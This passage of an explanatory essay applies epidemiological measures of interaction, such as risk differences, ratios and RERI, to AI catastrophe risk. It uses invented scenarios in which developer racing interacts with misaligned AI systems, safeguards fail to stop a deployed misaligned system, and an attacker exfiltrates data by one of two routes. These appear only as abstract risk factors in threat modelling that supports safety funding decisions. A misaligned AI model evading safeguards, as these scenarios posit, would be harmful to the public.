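The argument about splitting reverses for causes that act independently. In the earlier example, two independent 60% causes give a joint risk of 84%. Removing one lowers the risk by only 24 points, because the other still has a 60% chance of causing the catastrophe. Removing the second as well lowers it by a further 60 points. Each remedy makes the other more valuable, so they are complements.

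In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) work out how to divide a budget among such risks. They assume that each dollar raises the chance of surviving a given risk by a fixed amount, and that humanity has to survive all of the risks, so the goal is to maximise the product of the survival probabilities. For each risk, they divide the present chance of survival by the gain per dollar. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest ratio until that ratio rises to match the next lowest, and so on.

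Suppose the chances of surviving two risks are 50% and 60%, and a budget can add 20 percentage points to either one or be split between them. Spending it all on the first risk gives a total survival probability of 0.70 × 0.60 = 42%, and so does an even split. The best option is to spend three-quarters on the first and a quarter on the second, which raises both to 65% and total survival to 42.25%. The gain is small here, but the choice of which risk to reduce matters much more when the probabilities are more extreme. Elga and colleagues point out that if the chances of surviving two risks are 4% and 40%, raising the first to 9% is better than doubling the second to 80%.

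In this example, absolute differences favour the first project when they are measured on the outcome that matters, which is surviving both risks. That probability starts at 1.6% and rises to 3.6% with the first project or 3.2% with the second, a gain of 2.0 points against 1.6. Ratios also favour the first project, because it multiplies survival of the first risk by 2.25, while the second project multiplies survival of the second risk by only 2. The second project looks better only when each risk is measured separately, where the gains are 5 and 40 points. The expected-harm argument applies to total risk, so adding up reductions in separate risks can lead to the wrong choice.

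Elga and colleagues ran experiments in which a total of 2,072 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. Participants responded sensibly to how much the money would reduce each risk, but they spread the budget too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. These errors persisted when the descriptions emphasised the survival probabilities.

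How much this matters depends on the size of the risks. Ord notes in an appendix to *The Precipice* (2020) that such effects make very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. For example, independent risks of 10% and 20% give a total risk of 28%. Eliminating the smaller risk lowers the total by 8 percentage points and eliminating the larger lowers it by 18, so the larger risk is 2.25 times as important although it is only twice as big. With risks of 0.1% and 0.2%, the larger is 2.002 times as important. For most purposes, then, reductions in independent risks can simply be added up only if the risks are small.

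Ord also proposes that when risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more tractable, each should receive a share of the world's resources "in proportion to its contribution to total risk". *A critique of The Precipice*, an essay by four readers of the book, praises his mathematics of combined risks but objects to this rule. The essay traces the rule to an article by Owen Cotton-Barratt, which stated it as a conjecture without proof. It also argues that tractability differs too much between risks to ignore. Engineered pandemics, for example, are fairly well understood and mostly need engineering and regulation, while nobody has a precise account of how AI would go wrong.

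Interaction creates another difficulty for the rule, because a factor's contribution then depends on the order in which the factors end. In the high-risk example, racing contributes 12 points if it ends first and 4 if it ends second. The Shapley value averages each factor's contribution over the two orders, giving 8 points to racing and 20 to misalignment, which sum to 28. This is a reasonable way to divide blame or credit, but it is less useful for deciding what to fund, because a funder needs to know what the next remedy would achieve given what others are already doing.

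### The price of a percentage point

People who fund work on existential risk often think in absolute terms, usually in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. *How many EA 2021 USDs would you trade off* (2021), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, supports paying about $100 million to lower existential risk by one basis point, which equals the $10 billion per percentage point in the table above. For the same reduction, the post leans towards paying $300 million if a grant is urgent, leans weakly against $1 billion, and opposes anything far above $10 billion. A 2022 addition to the post calls the range from $100 million to $1 billion "relatively off-the-cuff" and more likely too low than too high.

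These are prices a funder might accept, and actual work could cost much more or much less. A commenter on *Thresholds 1 what does good look like for longtermism* guessed that work to slow down AI could lower existential risk at $1 million per basis point. The available estimates differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and none is based on much evidence.

Interventions with the same risk ratio can differ greatly in value. Without misalignment, racing doubles the risk in both of the invented examples. At a rough price of $100 million per basis point, ending racing would be worth $1 billion in the low-risk example, where it saves 0.1 percentage points, and $40 billion in the high-risk example, where it saves 4. Asteroids are a more extreme case. Ord puts their existential risk at about one in a million this century, which is a hundredth of a basis point. Eliminating that risk completely would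 be worth no more than $1 million at this price, even though the risk ratio would be infinite.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones uses absolute risk differently. US policymakers value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. Jones also notes that the United States in effect spent about 4% of GDP on a mortality risk of roughly 0.3% during the Covid-19 pandemic. Both calculations require an absolute risk, which can't be derived from the claim that a policy would halve the risk from AI.

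### Would ratios carry over better?

The best argument for ratios is that they may predict effects in new settings better than differences do. Evidence about AI risk will mostly come from situations unlike the one that matters, so researchers will have to apply their results to a different baseline. Suppose an experiment found that time pressure raised the share of misaligned models that testers missed from 5% to 10%. In a future laboratory where unhurried testers miss 20%, time pressure would raise the share to 40% if it doubles misses, or to 25% if it adds five percentage points. If one of these rules held across many settings, it would be the right one to use for prediction, even if the final decision needs a different scale.

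In medicine, researchers who combine trials of the same treatment can test whether its effect varies between trials by more than chance would explain. VanderWeele and Knol cite three surveys of such meta-analyses. In the first, which covered 125 meta-analyses, the effect varied significantly in 47% when measured as a risk difference and in 35% when measured as an odds ratio. In the second, which covered 78, it varied significantly in 35% for the risk difference, 29% for the odds ratio and 27% for the risk ratio. The third, which covered 1,889, also found more variation in the risk difference. VanderWeele and Knol caution that the tests may be better at detecting variation on the additive scale. The gap is also modest, and on each scale most of the meta-analyses in the first two surveys showed no significant variation.

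In a drug trial that Colnet and colleagues use as an illustration, treatment for high blood pressure multiplied the five-year risk of a stroke by 0.6 in patients at mild risk and in those at moderate risk. Someone who knew the ratio from one group could have predicted it in the other. But the treatment lowered the risk by only 0.6 percentage points in the first group, where it started at 1.5%, and by 8 points in the second, where it started at 20%. Preventing one stroke took 167 treatments in the first group and 13 in the second. A health service short of money would need these treatment numbers, and calculating them from the ratio requires the baseline risks.

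*Shall we count the living or the dead?* (Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues, 2021) builds on a 1958 paper by the biostatistician Mindel Sheps to give a theoretical reason to expect some ratios to be stable. Penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in patients whose infection is susceptible to it. If the same share of infections is susceptible in two populations, penicillin prevents the same share of cases in both, so the risk ratio is the same. Penicillin can also cause a severe allergic reaction in people who are sensitive to it. If the same share of people is sensitive in two populations, penicillin harms the same share of those who would otherwise have had no reaction. In that case the survival ratio is the same, meaning the chance of escaping the outcome with the exposure divided by the chance without it. Both conclusions assume that susceptibility is unrelated to the other causes of the outcome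 and that the drug never has the opposite effect.

Colnet and colleagues illustrate the second case with Russian roulette. A player has a one-in-six chance of being shot, but the game causes an extra death only if the player would otherwise have lived. Playing therefore adds 16.7 percentage points to the risk of death when the background risk is zero, but 10 points when it is 40%. The survival ratio is five-sixths in both cases.

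The two ratios can lead to very different predictions. An Israeli study found that a Covid-19 vaccine multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart, by 3.2. Huitfeldt and colleagues consider a patient whose risk is already 1%. The risk ratio implies that vaccination would raise it to 3.2%, while the survival ratio from the same study, 0.999973, implies about 1.003%. The increase predicted from the risk ratio is about 800 times larger, which might be enough to dissuade a doctor from vaccinating.

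The theory therefore gives little support to the ordinary risk ratio for harmful factors. *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes* (2016) shows that when the outcome is rare, a constant survival ratio implies a nearly constant risk difference, so the theory comes close to supporting the risk difference in that case. Doctors had already been advising one another to think in terms of "relative benefits and absolute harms". For AI, that would mean expressing the effect of a safety measure as a ratio and the effect of racing in percentage points.

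The advice is hard to apply consistently to racing. In the high-risk example, applying racing's survival ratio to the misaligned scenario gives a joint risk of 23.3%, the same as the rule for independent causes. But a treaty that ended racing would be protective, so the advice is to use its risk ratio, which is 0.5 without misalignment. Applying this to 23.3% gives 11.7%, not the 20% we started from. The advice therefore gives different answers depending on whether we regard racing as an intrusion or its absence as a treatment.

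Huitfeldt and colleagues accept that their reasoning needs a default state. For penicillin, the obvious default is not taking it, since hardly any of our ancestors did. For something like a person's sex, which has no obvious default, the researchers see no basis for expecting a stable effect on any scale. Competition between developers looks more like the second case, because it is not obvious whether the default is a world with several laboratories in a hurry or a world with none.

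They are even more sceptical of odds ratios. Matching two populations on everything that determines how individuals respond to a treatment does not make the odds ratios equal, unless it also makes every other measure equal or the treatment has no effect. Colnet and colleagues favour the risk difference. To apply it from one population to another, researchers need to adjust only for the characteristics that change the size of the effect, whereas with other measures they generally also have to adjust for whatever changes the baseline risk. But this advantage depends on the effect in percentage points being unrelated to the baseline risk. That is not the case in Russian roulette, and it cannot be the case for large effects on risks near 0% or 100%.

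None of this shows on which scale the effect of racing should be constant. If future evidence favours a constant ratio, it makes sense to multiply the new baseline by the previously estimated ratio, then compare the results in percentage points.

### Disputed baselines

The problem with that procedure is that nobody agrees on the baseline risk of AI catastrophe. Ord puts the chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI at one in ten, as part of a total existential risk of one in six. *Critical review of The Precipice* disputes his claim that the danger is unprecedented. Two people who disagree about the level of risk might still agree that a treaty would halve it, so they can at least discuss its effect as a ratio. But if one thinks the risk is 10% and the other 0.1%, the first expects the treaty to reduce it by 5 percentage points and the second by 0.05. At $100 million per basis point, they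 should be willing to pay $50 billion and $500 million respectively, so they still mostly disagree about the treaty even though they agree on the ratio.

Comparing two remedies doesn't require the absolute baseline, however, if both start from the same situation, because ratios and differences then rank them identically. In the high-risk example with both factors present, ending misalignment cuts the risk by 75% and ending racing cuts it by 37.5%, so ending misalignment is better whether the starting risk is 32% or 0.32%. If the remedies differ in cost, dividing each percentage cut by its cost still ranks them correctly by risk reduction per dollar. Ratios mislead when the starting points differ, as they did for the two groups of patients.

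Even when the baseline risk is unknown, knowing how the starting points compare is enough to rank the options. Suppose a forecaster reports that racing doubles the risk without misalignment and multiplies it by 1.6 with misalignment. Readers can't tell from these ratios alone where ending racing would reduce risk more. VanderWeele and Knol recommend expressing every risk relative to a single reference group, so the forecaster would also need to report that misalignment alone multiplies the baseline by five. In units of baseline risk, racing then adds 1 without misalignment and 5 × 0.6 = 3 with it. Ending racing would therefore reduce risk three times as much in the misaligned scenario, whether the baseline is 4% or 0.04%. Deciding how much to spend, or whether to work on pandemics instead, still requires an absolute figure.

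Ratios may also help identify causes. VanderWeele and Knol describe a 1959 paper by Cornfield and colleagues that found smoking had a far stronger relation to lung cancer than to other diseases when measured by ratio, although its relation to several diseases looked similar in absolute terms. Epidemiologists of the time took a specific effect as a sign of causation, so the ratio seemed the better guide. Similarly, if racing multiplied one type of AI accident by ten and left the rest almost unchanged, that would be a useful clue to how racing causes harm. It would not show that this type of accident deserved the most money, because a very rare accident may still be rare after becoming ten times as frequent.

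The choice of scale can influence decisions regardless of the merits. Colnet and colleagues cite two studies from 1992 in which doctors' willingness to treat depended on whether they saw a benefit in relative or absolute terms. A policymaker who reads that racing "doubles" a risk may be influenced in the same way, which is a reason to report the relative and absolute figures together.

### When speed helps in one case and harms in another

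The size of an effect matters in all these cases because resources are limited. With unlimited money, a government would end racing in every scenario where doing so saved anything. VanderWeele and Knol point out that crossover interactions, by contrast, matter even when resources are unlimited. In a breast cancer trial they describe, women under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor did better on the therapy without the drug tamoxifen, while all the other groups did better with it, so having enough tamoxifen for everyone would not be a reason to give it to all patients.

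Faster AI development might have a crossover effect of this kind. Suppose that speeding up the leading developer lowers the risk from 10% to 7% if that developer is the most careful one, because it gains time to test its systems before rivals catch up. If the leader is careless, speeding it up raises the risk from 15% to 25%. The effect is -3 points with the careful leader and +10 with the careless one, so IC is 13 points. A subsidy for the leading developer would then be a good idea only if the leader were careful, even if the subsidy cost nothing.

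It is hard to know whether the leading developer is careful or careless. With these invented numbers, speeding up the leader lowers the expected risk only if the chance that it is careful exceeds 10/13, or about 77%. At even odds, it would be better to leave the pace alone, with an expected risk of 12.5%. If an inspection could reliably show which kind of developer was ahead, a government could speed up only a careful leader, and the expected risk would fall to 11%. That reduction of 1.5 percentage points would be worth $15 billion at $100 million per basis point. A developer's own assurance that it is careful would be worth much less, since a careless developer could say the same.

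## What disease records show about measuring interaction

Epidemiologists can often count many cases of a disease in all four cells, which is impossible for an AI catastrophe. Disease records can therefore show how the measures behave with real data and how much data it takes to estimate them.

### Asbestos and smoking

VanderWeele and Knol take their main example from *Previous asbestos exposure and smoking habits in the county of Telemark, Norway* (Hilt, Langård and colleagues, 1986), a survey of men aged 40 and over. The risks of lung cancer are:

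| | No asbestos | Asbestos | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% | 0.56 points | 6.1 |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% | 3.55 points | 4.7 |

IC is 4.50 - 0.95 - 0.67 + 0.11, or 2.99 points. RERI is about 27 and the multiplicative interaction is 0.78. As in the high-risk example, the combined risk is higher than adding the two effects would give and lower than multiplying them would give. Together the two exposures add 4.39 points to the baseline risk. Smoking alone accounts for 0.84 points, asbestos alone for 0.56 and the interaction for 2.99, or 68% of the increase.

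VanderWeele and Knol conclude that removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives. If removal prevented the whole effect of asbestos, clearing the homes of 1,000 smokers would prevent about 36 lung cancers, compared with about six for 1,000 non-smokers. Someone who went by the risk ratios would start with the non-smokers. The homes are only an illustration, since the survey asked men about asbestos at work.

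The four risks may be projections. Hilt and colleagues questioned the men once and wrote that about 270 lung cancers "can be expected" among 21,453 of them over the next ten years. They expected about 110 of those cases among the 1,734 men who smoked and had worked with asbestos. That is a risk of 6.3%, but the table gives 4.5%, so it presumably uses different definitions or a different period.

Death counts show a similar pattern. *Age Standardized Lung Cancer Death Rates*, a table from a 1984 JAMA article, gives 11 deaths per 100,000 man-years with neither exposure, 58 with asbestos only, 123 with smoking only and 602 with both. The joint rate exceeds the additive prediction by 432 deaths per 100,000 man-years, while the multiplicative interaction is 0.93. The review *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, which traces the same ratios to a 1979 study of American insulation workers, calls this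 "an almost pure multiplicative effect". It also mentions that an additive model has been used for chrysotile miners in Quebec.

Studies of asbestos and smoking agree more about additive interaction than about multiplicative interaction. In each of the 12 studies in the meta-analysis *Synergy between asbestos and smoking on lung cancer risks* (1999), the joint effect exceeded the sum of the separate effects, and the average synergy index was 1.64. *Additive Synergism between Asbestos and Smoking in Lung Cancer Risk* (Ngamwong, Tangamornsuksan and colleagues, 2015) pooled 17 studies, and its results differed by study design. The ten case-control studies gave a synergy index of 1.44 and a multiplicative interaction of 0.91, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 1.30 that includes one. The seven cohort studies gave 1.11 and 0.51, so their effects were close to additive and clearly less than multiplicative.

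Some of the disagreement may come from how researchers defined the groups they compared. In one of the case-control studies, the "non-smokers" included people who smoked up to 14 cigarettes a day. Olsson, Vermeulen and colleagues (2017), in *Exposure–Response Analyses of Asbestos and Lung Cancer Subtypes in a Pooled Analysis*, combined the original data from 14 studies, with 16,901 patients and 20,965 controls. Among men, they found a joint effect that was more than additive and did not depart detectably from multiplicative. After half a century of research on two exposures that are fairly easy to define, epidemiologists are confident that IC is positive but still disagree about whether the ratios multiply.

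### Estimating interaction with regression

Researchers usually estimate interaction with a regression model, which allows them to adjust for age and other characteristics. They code each factor as 0 or 1 and include a product term, which is one factor multiplied by the other and so equals 1 only when both are present. What the coefficient of the product term measures depends on the model. The asbestos data give:

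| Model | Quantity modelled | What the product term measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Risk | IC | +2.99 points |
| Log-linear | Logarithm of risk | Logarithm of the multiplicative interaction, 0.78 | -0.25 |
| Logistic | Logarithm of odds | Logarithm of the same measure for odds ratios, 0.80 | -0.22 |

The same four risks give the product term a positive coefficient in the first model and a negative one in the other two. With two yes-or-no factors and a product term, each model has four coefficients for four risks, so all three fit perfectly. As Whitcomb and Naimi point out, the data therefore can't show which model is right.

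A product term near zero in a logistic model can be falsely reassuring. Standard software would show no interaction between the contraceptive pill and the factor V Leiden mutation. VanderWeele and Knol warn that a reader might conclude that "it does not matter" whether a woman carries the mutation when she decides whether to take the pill, even though the pill causes far more clots among carriers. A forecaster's finding that racing multiplies every kind of AI risk equally could be just as falsely reassuring about racing with misaligned systems.

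The study design limits which measures researchers can calculate. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)* (Vandenbroucke, von Elm and colleagues, 2007) describes the main designs. In a cohort study, researchers follow people over time and see who falls ill, which can give the risks directly. In a case-control study, they compare the past exposures of people with and without the disease. Because the researchers choose how many healthy people to include, the share of participants who are ill doesn't measure the risk of disease, and they can often calculate only odds ratios.

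Putting odds ratios into the RERI formula works if the disease is rare. For the asbestos data it gives 29 instead of 27. VanderWeele and Knol mention 10% as a common threshold for "rare", and the risk has to be below it in all four cells. Kalilani and Atashili give an example with a baseline risk of 5%, in which odds ratios produce an RERI of 7 when the true value is 4. Each factor alone doubles the risk in this example, so an RERI of 4 implies a joint risk of 35%, which is well above the threshold.

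### Why interactions need large samples

An interaction usually takes far more data to detect than the effect of a single factor. In the high-risk example, racing adds 12 points with misalignment and 4 without, so its average effect is 8 points, the same size as IC. The average is half the sum of the two effects, while IC is the difference between them, so IC's standard error is twice as large. Halving a standard error takes four times as many observations. With equal numbers in each cell and the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 150 observations per cell for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect, and about 600 for IC. In the low-risk example, detecting IC would take about 2,200 per cell.

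Interaction is often hard to measure because few deaths occur in the baseline group, the people with neither exposure. At a rate of 11 lung cancer deaths per 100,000 man-years, researchers who followed 10,000 unexposed non-smokers for ten years would expect only 11 such deaths, and every risk ratio in the study would have that small number in its denominator. Estimates are also imprecise when few people in a study were exposed. Among the women studied by Olsson and colleagues, only 15% of patients and 11% of controls had ever worked with asbestos, and even the odds ratio for asbestos alone was uncertain, at 1.12 with an interval from 0.95 to 1.31.

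A finding of "no interaction" may be almost uninformative when a study has too little data. *A nested case-control study of the effects of dust exposure* examined smoking, dust and chronic lung disease in coal workers and found no significant interaction on either scale. The estimated RERI was -0.08, but its interval ran from -1.58 to 1.42, so the data were compatible with substantial antagonism, substantial synergy or neither.

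VanderWeele and Knol add that when both factors raise the risk and the interaction is positive, a test for interaction generally has more power on the additive scale than on the multiplicative scale. This gives a second reason to use the additive scale, besides its relevance to decisions.

### What researchers report

Epidemiologists have nevertheless tended to report only the multiplicative measure. VanderWeele and Knol cite a 2009 review by Knol and colleagues of 75 studies, chosen at random from five leading epidemiology journals. Researchers assessed interaction in some way in 61% of the studies, but only one study reported an additive measure. VanderWeele and Knol attribute this to logistic regression software, which prints the multiplicative measure automatically, while the additive one takes extra work.

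The same two researchers published more demanding guidelines in 2012. Under these, a paper should give the risk or risk ratio for every combination of the factors relative to one reference group, the effect of each factor with and without the other, and both measures of interaction with their confidence intervals. It should also state which confounders the analysis adjusts for, and whether they concern one factor or both. Many papers instead give a separate ratio for each subgroup, such as 6.1 for asbestos among non-smokers and 4.7 among smokers. Readers cannot tell from those two ratios whether an unexposed smoker is at higher risk than an exposed non-smoker.

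Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report interaction on both the additive and multiplicative scales in *Synergy and Attenuation of Work-Related Factors in Musculoskeletal Disorders*. They used surveys of 210,500 Korean workers to study how physically demanding work combines with age, long hours and job strain. Pain was common (35% of workers had it in the arms or neck), so they calculated RERI from risk ratios instead of odds ratios. The combined effect of demanding work and age over 45 was more than additive and more than multiplicative, with RERIs of 0.40 for the arms and neck, 0.97 for the back and 1.03 for the legs, and product terms (ratios of odds ratios) of 1.30 to 1.37. The combined effect of demanding work and either long hours or job strain was less than additive and less than multiplicative.

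Lee and colleagues call the second pattern attenuation and stress that it doesn't mean long hours protect anyone. Overlap between independent causes may explain part of the pattern, because that overlap makes IC negative when an outcome is this common. The surveys also recorded work and pain at the same time, so some workers may have changed their hours because of the pain.

### Choosing a target and changing the circumstances

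A factor can predict where an intervention works best without affecting how well it works. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug whose effect differs by hair colour. Doctors could use that difference to decide whom to treat, but dyeing a patient's hair would not change the drug's effect, because hair colour is only a marker for some gene that changes it. Epidemiologists call it effect modification when the effect of one factor differs between groups defined by a second, and causal interaction when changing the second factor would change the effect of the first. Many researchers use the terms interchangeably, so a paper's wording may not reveal which one the study established.

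Showing causal interaction takes stronger evidence than showing effect modification, because researchers have to account for the confounders of both factors instead of just one. A confounder influences both an exposure and the outcome, and so distorts the apparent effect. VanderWeele and Knol discuss a trial that randomly assigned homeless adults to a housing programme meant to keep them out of hospital. If the programme worked better for people with part-time jobs, its managers could give those people priority. But they could not conclude that finding jobs for the others would make the programme work better for them, because the trial did not assign jobs at random and employment might be a sign of better mental health.

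The same distinction applies to racing and misalignment. Suppose records showed that hurried releases cause more accidents at companies whose models did badly in alignment tests. If the analysis had adjusted for the confounders of hurry, a regulator could reasonably slow those companies down first. But careless managers at those companies might also monitor their systems poorly. Better alignment might then do little to make hurry safer, because the poor monitoring would remain.

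An estimate of interaction can still be correct when there is unmeasured confounding. Suppose every racing developer also has weak computer security, which adds 5 points to the risk with or without misalignment. The estimates of p01 and p11 are then both 5 points too high, so the estimated effect of racing is wrong, but the errors cancel out in IC. In general, according to VanderWeele and Knol, the two factors must be independent, and a hidden confounder of one must not interact with the other on the scale in use. The first condition may not hold for AI, because racing may make misalignment more likely.

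### Cases that need both causes

The risks of disease with both exposures, each one alone and neither are sometimes enough to prove that some people fall ill only if they have both. If there were no such people, everyone who falls ill with both exposures would also fall ill with smoking alone, asbestos alone or neither, so the joint risk could not exceed the sum of the other three risks. In the asbestos data, that sum is 0.95 + 0.67 + 0.11 = 1.73%, while the joint risk is 4.50%. If the figures are right and free of confounding, at least 2.77% of people would get lung cancer with both exposures but not with one or neither.

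Dividing by the baseline risk turns this condition into an RERI above 2. Lower values are enough for the same conclusion if one is willing to assume that a factor never prevents the outcome in anybody:

| RERI | Assumption needed to conclude that some cases require both factors |
|---|---|
| Above 0 | Neither factor ever prevents the outcome |
| Above 1 | At least one of the factors never prevents the outcome |
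| Above 2 | None about prevention |

All three rows assume that researchers have controlled for the confounders of both factors. The assumption about prevention is easy to accept for smoking and lung cancer, but harder for alcohol and strokes, since alcohol may cause strokes in some people and prevent them in others. No data can verify this assumption. An RERI below the threshold does not rule out cases that need both causes.

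VanderWeele and Knol apply the test to a 2012 study of diarrhoea in Ecuador by Bhavnani and colleagues. Compared with people who had neither infection, the risk ratio was 2.63 for rotavirus alone, 1.13 for the parasite *Giardia* alone and 10.72 for both. RERI is 10.72 - 2.63 - 1.13 + 1 = 7.96, with a 95% interval from 3.13 to 18.92. The whole interval is above 2, which is strong evidence that some people fell ill only because they had both infections. This conclusion requires no assumption about whether either infection can prevent diarrhoea. If the estimates are correct, at least 5.96/10.72, or 56%, of the cases among people with both infections occurred this way.

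VanderWeele and Knol call an interaction pure when one factor has no effect without the other, as with hurried security and misalignment. They give the example of genetic variants on chromosome 15 that seem to raise the risk of lung cancer only in smokers. In a study of 1,836 patients and 1,452 controls at Massachusetts General Hospital, a variant alone accounted for 0.8% of the joint effect, smoking alone for 51% and the interaction for 48%. Even with more than 3,000 participants, the interval for the interaction's share ran from 33% to 62%.

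For AI, the individuals in such a test would be possible futures. RERI is 8 in the low-risk example, so some futures must end in catastrophe only when racing and misalignment occur together. In the high-risk example, RERI is exactly 2, which is enough to show this only if at least one of the factors never prevents a catastrophe. That assumption is debatable for racing, because rival developers might sometimes restrain one another. A positive result would still not show that the two factors physically act on each other.

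### What AI incident records would need

A list of AI incidents can't give a risk on its own, because it contains only cases. *Co-infection and interaction of enteric pathogens in acute diarrhea among children* (Zhang, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) reports intestinal pathogens in 53.6% of 670 children with diarrhoea in Guangzhou and in 27.8% of 400 children without it. Without the second group, the researchers would not have known how often children carry the same microbes harmlessly. An analyst of AI incidents would similarly need a denominator, such as the number of deployments in each of the four cells, or at least a sample of deployments in which nothing went wrong.

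One method, the case-only design, estimates multiplicative interaction without a denominator, but it gives no estimate of IC and is a poor fit for AI. If two factors are unrelated in the population, the association between them among the cases estimates their multiplicative interaction. VanderWeele and Knol illustrate this with 106 lung cancer patients who had never smoked. Of the 51 patients who had lived with other people's smoke, 37 lacked a gene called GSTM1, compared with 27 of the 55 who had not. The odds of lacking the gene are 37/14 and 27/28, and their ratio gives a multiplicative interaction of 2.74.

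The case-only design fails when one factor causes the other. In the mediation example, racing raises the chance of misalignment from 25% to 75%, but the factors do not interact. Suppose the risk of an incident is 4% with an aligned system and 20% with a misaligned one. Among 100 racing developers, we would expect 15 incidents with misaligned systems and one with aligned systems. Among 100 others, we would expect five and three. The case-only estimate of multiplicative interaction is (15/1)/(5/3) = 9, although the true value is one, so an analyst with only a list of incidents would report a large synergy that did not exist.

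The analyst would also need a measure of competitive pressure that does not depend on the incident. After an accident, investigators may notice signs of hurry they would otherwise have overlooked. Olsson and colleagues avoided a similar problem by estimating each person's asbestos exposure from their job, region and year, with a statistical model based on 27,958 personal measurements of fibres. For AI, one could score every developer in every month by a fixed rule, perhaps using the time between the end of training and release, or the lead over the nearest rival. Misalignment should also be judged independently of incidents. If people call a system misaligned because it caused an incident, every incident will appear to involve misalignment.

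The outcomes would have to be comparable as well. Zhang and colleagues counted a child as a case after three or more abnormal stools in 24 hours, whereas a list of AI incidents might include both a chatbot's wrong answer and the kind of swarm attack that Amodei describes. Developers may also differ in what they disclose. If the true numbers of incidents per 100 deployments match the high-risk example (4, 20, 8 and 32) but racing developers report only half of theirs, the recorded numbers are 4, 20, 4 and 16, and IC changes from 8 to -4. The multiplicative interaction stays at 0.8 because the under-reporting cancels out in the ratio, so the ratio would be the more trustworthy measure for incident data with this flaw.

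Large numbers of incidents could also make estimates look more precise than they are. If one flawed model causes 100 incidents at 100 customers, all 100 reflect the same training and the same decision to release it. In a comparison between developers, those incidents are closer to one observation than to 100, and only a handful of companies build the most capable systems.

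## Which causal structures make risks add or multiply

Because there are so few cases to count, people who estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe usually break it into steps, estimate each step and combine the results. Even before they choose any numbers, the rule for combining the steps largely determines how two risk factors will interact.

### Chains of steps

VanderWeele and Knol retell an example that Siemiatycki and Thomas published in 1981. A disease develops only if two independent stages both occur, as in several theories of cancer. Each stage has a probability of 1%, so the baseline risk is 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. One exposure raises the probability of stage one to 2%, and another raises the probability of stage two to 5%.

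| | Stage one | Stage two | Risk of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither exposure | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| First exposure only | 2% | 1% | 0.02% |
| Second exposure only | 1% | 5% | 0.05% |
| Both exposures | 2% | 5% | 0.10% |

The joint risk ratio of 10 is the product of the separate ratios, 2 and 5, so the multiplicative interaction is one. The interaction contrast (IC) is 0.10 - 0.02 - 0.05 + 0.01, or 0.04. But neither exposure changes the other's effect on the stage that the other acts on. The first doubles the probability of stage one whether or not the second is present.

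The same arithmetic applies to AI if stage one is a developer deploying a misaligned system and stage two is safeguards failing to stop it. Rushed testing might double the probability of the first, and poor monitoring might multiply the probability of the second by five. RERI is then 4, which is above the threshold of 2, so some catastrophes would happen only with both rushed testing and poor monitoring, even though neither factor makes the other worse. A positive IC is still useful for deciding what to fix, because better testing prevents five times as many catastrophes when monitoring is poor as when it is good.

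Racing could affect both stages. If it leads to rushed testing and poor monitoring, racing by itself raises the risk from 0.01% to 0.10%. That is a tenfold increase, although neither stage becomes more than five times as likely.

Misalignment is part of a step in this chain, not an influence on one. Without a misaligned system, the chain can't produce a catastrophe, so p00 and p01 are both zero. Suppose a misaligned system is certain to be deployed whenever one exists, and racing raises the chance that safeguards fail from 1% to 5%. Then p10 is 1%, p11 is 5% and IC is 4 percentage points, but the multiplicative interaction is undefined because calculating it requires dividing by zero. A chain therefore makes ratios multiply for two factors that act on different steps, but not for a factor and a step that it acts on.

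In a chain, halving the probability of any step halves the risk, so the best target is the step that is cheapest to halve, even if its probability is already low. If the same money would instead lower any step's probability by the same number of percentage points, it reduces the risk most when spent on the least likely step. For example, steps with probabilities of 50% and 20% give a risk of 10%. Taking ten points off the first lowers the risk to 8%, while taking them off the second lowers it to 5%. This is nearly the reverse of Elga and colleagues' rule for independent risks, which gives priority to the risk that humanity is least likely to survive.

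### Separate routes

Suppose instead that a misaligned system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, terrorists using AI have an independent 5% chance of causing one, and there is no other background risk. The chance of escaping both is 0.90 × 0.95, so the total risk is 14.5%. This is slightly less than the sum of 15%, so IC is -0.5 points, which matches the benchmark for independent causes. Each remedy's benefit barely depends on the other, so a funder can compare them by how many percentage points of risk each removes per dollar.

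When an attacker has to choose between two routes, the combined risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who could smuggle out stolen data through hidden network traffic or through an insider with a USB stick, but who can't try both without risking exposure. If the first method works 10% of the time and the second 5%, an attacker who picks the better one succeeds 10% of the time. The second method adds no risk while the first is available, so IC is -5 points. Blocking only the second method doesn't reduce the risk, and blocking only the first still leaves a risk of 5%. The two remedies are complements, so a defender who blocks one method has more reason to block the other.

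Many realistic models combine chains with separate routes, which can create multiplicative interaction where the chain alone has none. Suppose an unrelated route adds 0.05 percentage points to every risk in the two-stage table, making them 0.06%, 0.07%, 0.10% and 0.15%. IC is still 0.04 percentage points, but the multiplicative interaction rises from 1 to 1.29. An analyst who counts only catastrophes caused by misaligned systems would therefore disagree about multiplicative interaction with one who counts every AI catastrophe, even if they agreed about every cause.

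VanderWeele and Knol describe a proposal by Thompson (1991) about how the effects of factors that do not interact biologically should combine. The effects should multiply if a disease needs several stages, and add if a single harmful event is enough to cause it. They should also multiply if the disease occurs only when several beneficial events all fail to happen. For example, if three independent inspections each catch a fatal flaw half the time, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. Cancelling one inspection doubles that risk to 25%, and cancelling two raises it to 50%.

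But we can't infer the causal structure from whether effects add or multiply. VanderWeele and Knol point out that additive effects could come from a chain whose factors partly counteract each other, and multiplicative effects could come from separate routes whose factors reinforce each other. If a forecaster's estimates for racing and misalignment multiplied, that would not show that the forecaster had a chain in mind, let alone that one exists.

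### AND and OR gates

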